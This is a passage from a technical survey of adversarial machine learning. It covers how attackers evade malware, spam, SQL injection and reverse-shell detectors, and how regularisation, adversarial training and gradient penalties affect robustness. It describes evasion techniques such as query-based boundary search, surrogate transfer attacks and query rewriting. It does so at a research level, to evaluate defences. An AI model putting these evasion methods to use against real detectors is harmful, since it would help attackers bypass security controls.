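Adversarial training also looked very effective on a related problem. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) built a detector for commands that make a compromised Linux machine connect to an attacker, who can then control it. These commands use programs already on the machine, so they are hard to distinguish from an administrator's work. The harmless examples came from a company network of about 50,000 machines. The researchers created the malicious ones by filling in templates of known attacks with varying addresses, file names and other details.

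Here the attacker gets no feedback because only security staff see the detector's output, so the attacker has to choose changes from general knowledge of Linux and published attacks. Trizna and colleagues tested three kinds of change on four models. The first puts up to 128 characters of harmless commands before the malicious command, the second rewrites the malicious command in an equivalent form, and the third does both. Of the 15 rewriting tricks they reviewed, only four leave a trace in the log the detector reads, so the other 11 have no effect on the detector.

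Without adversarial training, even these blind attacks worked. A model made of many small decision trees caught 99.94% of unmodified attacks at one false alarm per 100,000 harmless commands. Its accuracy stayed at 93% or more when harmless text came first, but fell to zero when the attacker applied all the rewrites. An analysis of its decisions suggests that it failed because it relied far more on dots than on any other feature, since malicious commands usually contain an internet address with dots. One of the rewrites expresses the address as a single number, without dots.

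Adversarial training made all three attacks ineffective against all four models. Trizna and colleagues describe the defender as unaware of the attacker's exact changes and data. This is accurate for the first attack, because the defender trained with harmless commands from the company's own logs and the attacker took them from a public collection. It is less accurate for the rewriting attack, because they report training on partially rewritten commands. These must have included rewritten addresses, since they attribute the reduced importance of the dot after training to them. They also accept that rewrites missing from the training data could still evade the detector, although they argue that the strict grammar of shell commands leaves few of them.

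### Rewriting that the detector has not seen

*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) tested a hardened SQL injection detector on changes that were absent from its adversarial training. The detector uses a small language model, DistilBERT, to turn each query into a list of numbers. Three classifiers each use these numbers to estimate how likely the query is to be an attack, and a small neural network combines their estimates. The adversarial training hardened only this last network, by shifting each of its six inputs (two probabilities from each classifier) by 0.10 in the direction that increased its loss.

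The network was 99.81% accurate on unmodified data and 99.77% accurate under this attack. But the attack is very mild. If all three classifiers estimate the probability of SQL injection at 0.99, the attack can lower their estimates only to 0.89, which still clearly indicates injection. A query rewritten to fool the classifiers themselves could lower the estimates much further.

Musoke and colleagues then rewrote the 2,291 malicious test queries in five fixed ways and measured how many the detector still caught. They compared the detector with the best of the three classifiers, an SVM, used alone and without hardening.

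| Rewriting | Hardened detector | SVM alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.74% | 99.83% |
| Random capitals | 99.74% | 99.83% |
| Tabs for spaces | 99.74% | 99.83% |
| Web-address encoding | 99.17% | 99.61% |
| Web-address encoding and random capitals | 99.17% | 99.61% |
| Comments inside the query | 96.38% | 97.21% |

Inserting comments raised the number of missed attacks from 6 to about 83. The hardened detector was slightly worse than the plain SVM in every row of the results, and Musoke and colleagues conclude that it has no advantage against rewritten queries. The rewrites were the same for every query and did not depend on the detector's response, so an attacker guided by that response would probably evade detection more often.

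Rewriting queries with capitals and tabs had no effect, but the hardening was not the reason. DistilBERT's first processing step converts everything to lower case and treats all white space alike, so the classifiers receive the same input for the original and the rewritten query. An attacker can't get around this kind of preprocessing by searching harder, but it protects only against changes that the designer anticipated.

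The same early step can also create a weakness. Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined attacks on detectors of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a malicious script in a web page. The original detectors knew only the most common 10% of the tokens in their data and replaced all others with the same placeholder. A rewrite that produces an unfamiliar token can therefore erase the evidence before the neural network receives it, and smoothness in the network cannot restore it. The original study also did not check that its rewritten scripts still worked. Pasini and colleagues trained the attacker with an automatic check for both problems, and more than 96% of the resulting attacks still escaped detection.

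*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) reports that its detector reached 99.67% accuracy and resisted random noise in the features, but leaves testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

The obvious next step is to test ModSec-AdvLearn against an attack tool that played no part in its training. Candidates include AdvSQLi and the method in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026), which uses language models to write new injections and a MySQL database to check them. Karakoc and Yilmaz tried these injections on ten firewalls, including ModSecurity with its first three rule sets, but not on ModSec-AdvLearn.

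## How a smooth score can help the attacker

An attacker can also use regularisation when training a surrogate model, on which they build attacks to use against the real detector. In a study of these transfer attacks, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates worked better on other models, although strongly regularised detectors were also harder to evade than weakly regularised ones of the same type. A simple decision boundary can also make it easier to find an evasion by querying the detector, even when the only response is "blocked" or "passed".

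### How much of an attack transfers

Let ℓ be the detector's loss on a malicious input, which is the score with its sign reversed, so the attacker wants to raise ℓ. A small change δ to the input raises ℓ by about δ·∇ℓ. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore raise ℓ the most, by about ε‖∇ℓ‖, by moving the input a small distance ε along ∇ℓ.

An attacker who has only a surrogate, with loss ℓ̂, moves along the surrogate's gradient instead:

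δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

The detector's loss then rises by

δ·∇ℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ ≤ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the detector's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, limits the damage from any attack of this size. The cosine is the share of that damage that a transfer attack achieves.

Suppose the detector's gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate's is (0, 2), and the attacker can move 0.1. An attacker who knows the detector's gradient can raise the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An attacker who relies on the surrogate changes only the second feature, which raises the loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, or 80% as much. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, since a gradient of (0, 20) leads to the same step.

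This calculation treats the loss as a straight line over the whole change. Demontis and colleagues point out that this can hold even for large changes if the model is strongly regularised, because its score then curves little. On a smooth detector, a gradient measured at the starting point therefore remains a good guide for longer. (If the attacker faces a limit other than straight-line distance, the dual norm of the gradient replaces its length, and the formula for the share changes slightly.)

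The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular examples in its training data. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the loss at an attack point when they retrain the surrogate on different samples:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where E is the average over training samples. An attack on an overfitted surrogate can end up in one of the dips in its score and look successful, but the real detector learned from other examples and probably has no dip there. A regularised surrogate has fewer dips, so the attack has to follow patterns that both models have learned.

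### Pairs of models on digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested this with their pairs of weakly and strongly regularised models, such as the linear SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01. They attacked five types of model on handwritten 8s and 9s and on the Drebin features of Android apps. The simulated attacker had no access to the detector and sent it no queries, but could train surrogates on separate data of the same kind. The attacks used their whole budget instead of stopping at the surrogate's boundary, because the detector's boundary might lie further away.

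Each pair of figures in the table gives the weakly regularised model first and the strongly regularised one second. The "direct" columns show how often the model failed when the attacker knew it completely. The "surrogate" columns show how often attacks built on the model worked against other models, averaged over 12 targets, including two random forests.

| Model | Digits, direct | Digits, surrogate | Drebin, direct | Drebin, surrogate |
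|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% → 19% | 22% → 69% | 98% → 27% | 43% → 62% |
| Logistic regression | 89% → 60% | 31% → 51% | 84% → 57% | 53% → 64% |
| Ridge regression | 100% → 83% | 21% → 43% | 99% → 34% | 25% → 44% |
| Gaussian SVM | 17% → 10% | 57% → 68% | 49% → 17% | 51% → 62% |
| Neural network | 31% → 21% | 56% → 66% | 57% → 35% | 58% → 62% |

On the digits, the attacker's budget was a straight-line distance of 1 for direct attacks and 2 for surrogate attacks, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A distance of 1 can change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each. On Drebin, the attacker could add 5 features in a direct attack and 30 in a surrogate attack. The detection threshold on Drebin gave 0.5% false alarms.

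Strong regularisation reduced the success of direct attacks and increased the success of surrogate attacks in every row. The significance tests imply that each difference had the same direction in at least nine of the ten repetitions at the budgets tested. The linear SVM shows some of the largest effects, perhaps because its two values of C differ by a factor of 10,000, while those of the logistic regression on digits differ by a factor of only 10.

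These experiments also provide the controlled comparison that the SQL injection studies lacked, because the features, the data and the type of model stay the same within each pair. Rescaling can't explain the improvement, since it leaves evasion rates unchanged.

However, the protection weakened as the attacker's budget grew. At a distance of 2, the strongly regularised linear SVM misclassified 79% of the digits, and at a distance of 5 every model in the table misclassified all of them. On Drebin, 27% of malware evaded the same type of SVM after 5 added features, 56% after 10 and 95% after 30.

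Gradient size predicted vulnerability only within a pair of models of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the digit models, but the weakly regularised ridge regression failed more often. Gradient size is therefore not a reliable way to compare different types of model, and neither is the variance V.

### When both sides regularise

Regularising a detector makes its gradient smaller but can also make the gradient's direction easier to guess. Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of linear SVMs with the same settings on separate samples of digits. With weak regularisation (C = 100), the cosine between the two models' gradients averaged 0.14. With strong regularisation (C = 0.01), it averaged 0.88, so an attacker could learn nearly the right direction from different data.

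The help a smooth score gives the attacker can outweigh the benefit of the smaller gradient. At a distance of 2 on the digits, a transfer attack caused a 27% error rate when attacker and defender both used C = 100, and 70% when both used C = 0.01 (stronger regularisation). If the attacker copied the defender's settings, stronger regularisation would have made the defender worse off. On Drebin, with 10 added features, stronger regularisation instead reduced evasion from 83% to 38%.

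But an attacker can train a surrogate with different settings from the defender's. The best surrogate for the digit task was the SVM with C = 0.01, which caused 80% errors in the weakly regularised SVM and 70% in the strongly regularised one. Regularising the detector therefore still helped against the best surrogate, though less than in a direct attack, where errors fell from 100% to 79%.

The choice of surrogate also matters to defenders, because testing with a poor one makes a detector look safer than it is. On Drebin, attacks that added 30 features evaded the strongly regularised SVM 25% of the time when they were crafted on an overfitted surrogate SVM (C = 100) and 90% of the time when they were crafted on one with C = 0.01. Attacks crafted directly on the detector succeeded 95% of the time.

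A good surrogate didn't need much data. On the digits, attacks crafted on the strongly regularised SVM at a distance of 2 caused a 64% error rate in the other models when the SVM was trained on a fifth of the surrogate data, compared with 69% when it was trained on all of it.

Attacks also transferred to random forests, which have no usable gradient. A forest's score moves in steps, so the standard gradient attack can't work on it directly. Attacks built on other models raised the forests' errors on digits from 2% to about 50% at a distance of 1. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that classified a digit as an 8 if one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attacks were much less effective on Drebin, where at most 15% of malware evaded the forests after 30 additions. They changed only a few features, so they were unlikely to affect all the trees.

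### Evasion with yes-or-no answers

Some attackers have no suitable data for a surrogate and can only submit inputs and see which ones pass. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries such an attacker needs to evade a linear detector. In their main example, a spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter.

The attacker has an ideal message, a price for changing each feature, one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. If the features are numbers, the method goes as follows:

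1. Change the flagged message one feature at a time to match the passing message until the filter's answer flips. The last feature changed must affect the score.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving to find the boundary, then move a fixed distance to the passing side.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature has to move before the answer flips back. A feature that has to move only half as far as another has twice the weight.
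4. Return to the ideal message and change the feature with the most weight per unit of cost until the message passes.

Each yes-or-no answer halves the range in which the boundary can lie, so ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its length. The attacker can get as close as desired to the cheapest possible evasion, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. (Polynomial growth means growth no faster than some fixed power, such as the square or the cube.)

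Repeated halving doesn't work with 0-or-1 features. Lowd and Meek prove that just finding out whether a feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But an attacker doesn't need to know this about every feature. Starting from a passing message, their second method undoes every unnecessary change, then looks for single changes that can each replace two others, and repeats until neither step helps. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to affect the score more than some two of the current changes combined, so the method would have found a replacement. The result therefore has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Treating this as a bound on the attacker's loss assumes that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

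Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy (logistic regression). The attacker knew only a list of English words. With a list of 1,000 common words, a typical attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. The typical result changed at most 17% more features than the smallest successful evasion, and no result changed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered.

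Evading the naive Bayes filter took two to three times as many word changes as evading the maximum entropy filter, and more queries. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. This fits the results for Sec-SVM, where a cap on the weights also forced the attacker to make more changes. But more even weights only made the search longer, and the attacker still evaded the filter with close to the fewest word changes possible. Both filters also wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, and a more realistic threshold would have made evasion easier.

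### Detectors with one convex class

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends these results to some curved boundaries. The extended results require only that either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Any linear detector meets this condition, as does a detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

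Suppose the flagged set is convex and the attacker wants to keep the total size of the changes across all features small. The attacker picks a size C and tries changing each feature alone, up and down, by C. With d features this takes at most 2d queries. If one of these inputs passes, the attacker has an evasion with a total change of C. If the detector flags them all, it must also flag every weighted average of them, because the flagged set is convex. These averages include every input with a total change of C or less, so any evasion must need a larger change. The attacker then raises or lowers C and tries again.

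Suppose a detector has 62 numerical features and the smallest change that evades it has a size between 1 and 1,000. Finding an evasive change within 10% of the smallest size takes seven rounds, or at most 2 × 62 × 7 = 868 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than the detector has features.

If the set of inputs that pass the detector is convex, the smallest change that evades detection may involve several features at once, so testing features separately isn't enough. A randomised method still finds that change with a polynomial number of queries. But if the flagged set is convex and the size of a change is measured by straight-line distance, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

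The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for convex sets in general. The slope of the score doesn't matter because the attacker never sees the score. If regularisation moves the boundary twice as far away, the attacker must change the input twice as much, but the number of queries depends only on the range of distances from which the search starts. Regularisation that straightens the boundary also brings the detector closer to the shape that these methods need. If the boundary winds, the detector might flag all 2d test inputs even though a much smaller change in a direction between them would evade it.

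Several of the assumptions fail for programs and SQL queries. The theorems assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any list of numbers, but the problem-space constraints prevent the attacker from submitting any list they like. Most of the detectors in the earlier sections use 0-or-1 features, so an attacker can't raise one gradually until the answer flips. The theorems also assume that the detector stays the same during the search, but an operator might retrain it or block the sender. Nelson and colleagues add that if the search starts from the intended attack, the queries make the attacker's purpose easy to infer. The theorems show that yes-or-no answers don't protect a simple boundary in principle, but they don't establish how many queries it takes to find a working SQL injection.

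### Turning pass or block into a graded score

WAF-A-MoLE's search stalls against a firewall that returns only yes-or-no answers. In *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls*, Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues have the attacker estimate the missing score. Their tool, ML-Driven, learns from the injections the firewall has already blocked or passed to estimate how likely a new one is to pass. An evolutionary algorithm then produces variants of the injections with the highest estimates. Appelt and colleagues report that the tool was effective and efficient at generating injections that got past firewalls.

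The estimate works much like a surrogate model. Even if the firewall consists entirely of abrupt rules, the attacker's own model can give graded estimates, which let the search compare two blocked injections. But the model needs some informative examples. If the firewall has blocked every injection so far, the results provide little basis for ranking one above another.

### Distance and secrecy as defences

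Direct attacks on regularised models suggest that smoothness still forces attackers to make larger changes to evade detection. How much this helps the defender depends on whether anything limits the size of those changes, and for malware often nothing does. Adding thirty features was enough to evade the strongly regularised Drebin SVM 95% of the time, and the code insertions that evaded Sec-SVM typically added more.

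Hiding the score slows the search, but every input that evaded the detector before still does. The delay can be useful, since an operator may well notice 10,000 test messages and block their sender. It is less useful against AdvSQLi, which needed only about ten queries on average for the injections it got past ModSecurity. Hiding the score gives no protection against the transfer attacks that Demontis and colleagues tested, because the attacker sends the detector nothing until the evasive input is finished.

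## Smoothness penalties in neural networks and how they fared under stronger attacks

Some neural network defences left the score visible but made its gradient useless, which accidentally slowed attackers much as hiding the score does. These defences looked robust until someone changed the attack. Penalties that smooth the network's response to its inputs did better, and two of them kept most of their protection under much stronger attacks. The experiments date from 2016 to 2024, and nearly all use images, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly.

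### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest attack on an image network. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each step and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

The extra steps matter much more when the loss is curved. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The network classified 38.0% of the images correctly after a one-step attack but only 0.2% after 20 steps. After they trained it further on attack examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. This training had made the loss less curved, so one step was nearly as effective as 20. A smooth network can be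 attacked efficiently, as the transfer experiments also suggested, but there are fewer successful attacks to find.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking is defensive distillation. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Distillation goes as follows:

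1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 50.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels, and they were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the dips that attackers exploit. The defence cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

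Arithmetic explains most of this success. Suppose that the network learns at T = 50 to favour the right class over another by about 150 to 1. The two scores divided by 50 must then differ by 5, so the scores themselves differ by 250. At T = 1 the difference is still 250, and the other class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient of the usual loss for an image of class y is

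∇ℓ = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ (summed over the other classes)

With p_y equal to 1 and every other probability equal to 0, all the terms vanish, so the attack has no direction to move in and returns the original image. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, observed this on two of their three datasets. The distilled network's apparent robustness disappeared when they used images crafted against another network.

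The decision boundary lies where z_y equals the largest other score, whatever the temperature. Dividing all the scores by 50 therefore changes none of the network's decisions, but it restores the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the scores in this way and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack turned 96.4% of handwritten digits into a wrong digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each common measure of the size of a change. All three succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradient. They altered images until an undefended network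 was very confident in the wrong answer, then showed those images to the distilled network.

### Defences tested and broken

Many later defences had the same weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to resist attackers with full access but had no proof of it. Seven depended on gradients being useless to the attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Without added adversarial training, the six had between 0% and 9% accuracy left under attack.

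The attacks were adapted versions of gradient descent. Some defences first clean up the image with an operation that has no gradient. Since the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the clean-up as normal but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

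The two defences that did not depend on useless gradients were forms of adversarial training. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 0.031 (about 8/255), and the attacks did not invalidate its published claims.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences, but no single strategy would have defeated them all. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning to each defence.

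Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, nevertheless automated a minimum test, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. One of the four replaces the usual loss with

−(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores can't hide the gradient. Another attack, which uses no gradients, tries random changes and keeps those that help, much as WAF-A-MoLE does with queries.

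Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on 49 deterministic networks. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One network's accuracy was 81.30% on unmodified images and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss, but 40.22% under all four attacks together.

### Checks for a claim of robustness

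These failures left recognisable signs, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several that a tester can look for. Turned into requirements, they are:

- Success should grow with the attacker's budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, as explained earlier.
- Random sampling within the limit should not find successful changes where a gradient attack finds none.
- Attacks that lack access to the network, including attacks transferred from a surrogate, should not do better than direct ones. An attacker with full access can always ignore it and use the weaker method.
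- Attacks with many steps should do at least as well as attacks with one.

One of the networks that Croce and Hein tested clearly failed the third check. Its creators had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. The better of the two PGD-style attacks reduced this to 32.34%, and another attack that relies on gradients had no effect. The random search, which uses only the network's scores, reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

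Failing a check means the reported figure is too high, but the defence may still offer some protection. On handwritten digits, the same random search also beat the gradient attacks on a well-known adversarially trained network, but only by 2 points. The network still had 88.50% accuracy under all four attacks. Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a defender has to rule out every possible attack.

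### Penalising the input gradient

A penalty on the input gradient makes the network smooth at the training examples themselves. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimised

ℓ(x) + λ·‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea goes back to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun used it to improve accuracy on new data. Training takes longer because it has to differentiate the gradient as well as the loss.

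On three sets of digit and letter images, networks trained this way resisted attacks crafted on other networks much better than ordinary networks did. They seemed vulnerable to direct attacks, however, so a test with transferred attacks alone would have greatly overstated the protection. Attacks crafted on them also fooled all the other networks equally well. Demontis and colleagues later found the same pattern with strongly regularised models.

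The penalty can also be matched to the attack. If every pixel may change by up to ε, a small worst-case change raises the loss by about ε·Σ|∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|, by the same dual-norm argument as for linear detectors. Minimising the loss plus this amount therefore approximates adversarial training, without any search for attack examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used

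0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·Σ|∂ℓ/∂xᵢ|

where σ corrects for the way the network rescales pixel values. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, it had 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Each training step took about 63% as long as a step of adversarial training.

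Earlier attempts at this scale had failed, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the nonlinear function between the layers. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient of a network that uses ReLU therefore changes abruptly as the input varies, which makes a penalty on the gradient very hard to minimise. GeLU is a similar function with a rounded corner. The researchers trained an older design, ResNet-50, with each function. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under attack was 6.82% for ReLU and 30.00% for GeLU. With adversarial training, it was 31.60% for ReLU and 32.64% for GeLU, so the choice of function made little difference.

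Gradient size probably does not fully explain robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushed the gradient to concentrate on object edges in the image without directly limiting its size. The network trained with this penalty had 35.02% accuracy under the same attack.

### Penalising curvature

A small gradient doesn't protect an image if the loss bends upwards nearby. Suppose that an image can tolerate a rise of c in its loss before the network misclassifies it. Let G be the length of the gradient there, and ν the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic and show that the smallest successful change has a length of at least

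(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction, which was roughly true of their adversarially trained networks. If c = 1 and G = 0.1, a straight-line estimate puts the boundary at a distance of 10, but with a curvature of 10 the formula gives 0.44.

Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

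Here z is a unit vector based on the signs of the gradient, along which the loss tends to curve most, and h is the step length. The penalty allows a large gradient as long as it stays nearly the same close to the image. They applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a wide ResNet trained with CURE had 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who proposed CURE, ran some of the checks on it. Accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 steps, and an attack that used no gradients was less effective than the direct attack, as expected if the model is not masking its gradients.

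AutoAttack later reduced CURE's figure to 38.50%. The drop was about the same size as that of a standard adversarially trained network, which fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. CURE's protection was therefore real, although slightly smaller than first reported.

### Bounding every layer

Gradient and curvature penalties act near the training images. Another approach tries to keep the Lipschitz constant small everywhere by limiting the constant of each layer. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a change may together multiply it by up to 1,024. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network.

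Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pursued this by keeping the rows of each weight matrix W close to perpendicular and of length 1. The penalty is

(β/2) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. After each ordinary training step, they take one step to reduce the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)·W − β·WWᵀW

This shrinks any direction the layer stretches and expands any it compresses. A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of two layers' outputs where an ordinary network adds them, because adding could double a change.

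The constraint is approximate and covers only the hidden layers, while ordinary weight decay controls the last layer. The network as a whole therefore has no fixed Lipschitz constant. Even a known constant would protect an image only in proportion to its margin, which is how the certificates in the next section work.

Parseval networks were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, at 96.28% against 95.63%. When the attack changed the image by about 1% of its norm, Parseval networks were 81.76% accurate and ordinary networks 76.62%. The ordinary networks already used weight decay and dropout, so this gain was beyond what standard regularisation provided. When the change was a little over 2%, the gap narrowed to 69.10% against 67.21%, while an ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.87%.

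These figures all come from the one-step attack, which can miss most successful changes, as it did on the ordinary network that went from 38.0% to 0.2%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes Parseval networks as more robust than ordinary ones, but Cisse and colleagues' experiments don't establish that for stronger attacks. Newer networks enforce a constant of exactly 1, which removes the doubt about the bound, but the 2024 work on robust classification described earlier found that these networks were still hard to make robust on unseen images.

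### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets but not the network's architecture. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.91 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.01 instead of 0. The loss is then lowest when the right class's score is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, higher than each of the others, so training no longer pushes the scores further and further apart.

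*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing improved accuracy on unmodified images and under four kinds of attack, with no extra computation in training. But although label smoothing limits the difference between two class scores, it does not control how far an image must move before that difference reaches zero. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label smoothing defeated most gradient attacks but did not give real or stable robustness. Larger steps, several restarts or a different starting point were enough to break the defence.

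Label smoothing can also make the evaluation of a better defence misleading. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combined adversarial training with heavy smoothing. The resulting network was very accurate on unmodified images and looked more robust under PGD, but the apparent gain in robustness came from gradient masking.

Distillation makes the scores very large, while label smoothing keeps them small. Both interfere with gradient attacks, so a tester can't recognise gradient masking from the size of the scores alone.

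### Flatness in the weights

Researchers also use "smooth" and "flat" for a different property, in which the loss changes little when the *weights* change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains for this:

minimise over w: max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Σ ℓ(yᵢ, g(xᵢ; w + v))

The formula looks like adversarial training, but it applies the worst-case change v to the weights instead of the input. It is meant to improve accuracy on new data. An evasion attacker can't change the weights, so any protection against evasion has to be indirect.

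Sensitivity to weight changes and sensitivity to input changes are different properties, as the linear score w·x shows. A weight change of length ρ can alter the score by at most ρ‖x‖, and an input change of length ε by at most ε‖w‖. The first limit doesn't depend on the weights, so we can't infer from it how steeply the score responds to the input. *HERO* (2021), a method for making networks tolerate rounding of their weights, draws the same distinction. It penalises curvature as CURE does, but with respect to the weights instead of the input.

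In neural networks, smoothness does seem to have some connection to robustness. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. They suggest it as a less computationally demanding substitute for adversarial training in some situations. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports a benefit from SAM alone, and attributes it to the network learning features that are harder to disturb.

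*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) studied adversarially trained networks. Those with flatter loss under attack, meaning loss that changed less when the weights changed, tended to be more robust on new images. Flatness may therefore help robustness carry over from training images to new ones, much as dropout did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the training already targeted the attack.

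### How much protection remained

The table compares the gradient and curvature penalties with adversarial training. All the figures under attack come from AutoAttack.

| Network and images | Penalty | Limit per pixel | No attack | Under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | Gradient | 4/255 | 77.78% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU, ImageNet | Gradient | 4/255 | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
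| ResNet-50 with ReLU, ImageNet | Gradient | 4/255 | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Curvature | 8/255 | 83.11% | 38.50% | 44.04% |

(The last row compares two separately published networks, so not all of the difference is due to the penalty.)

Except on the ReLU network, the penalties achieved about 87% to 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), an earlier study of the gradient penalty, found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training was about 5 points ahead but took more than twice as long.

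Both penalties reduce ordinary accuracy. The Swin transformer fell from 84.19% to 77.78%, and the wide ResNet from 94.6% to 83.1%. Adversarial training causes a similar drop.

Even the best-defended networks misclassified about 40% of images under attack. In the 2020 tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which used adversarial training with extra data, had 59.53% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. By 2024, a larger Swin transformer had reached 59.56% on ImageNet at 4/255.

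### From pixels to code

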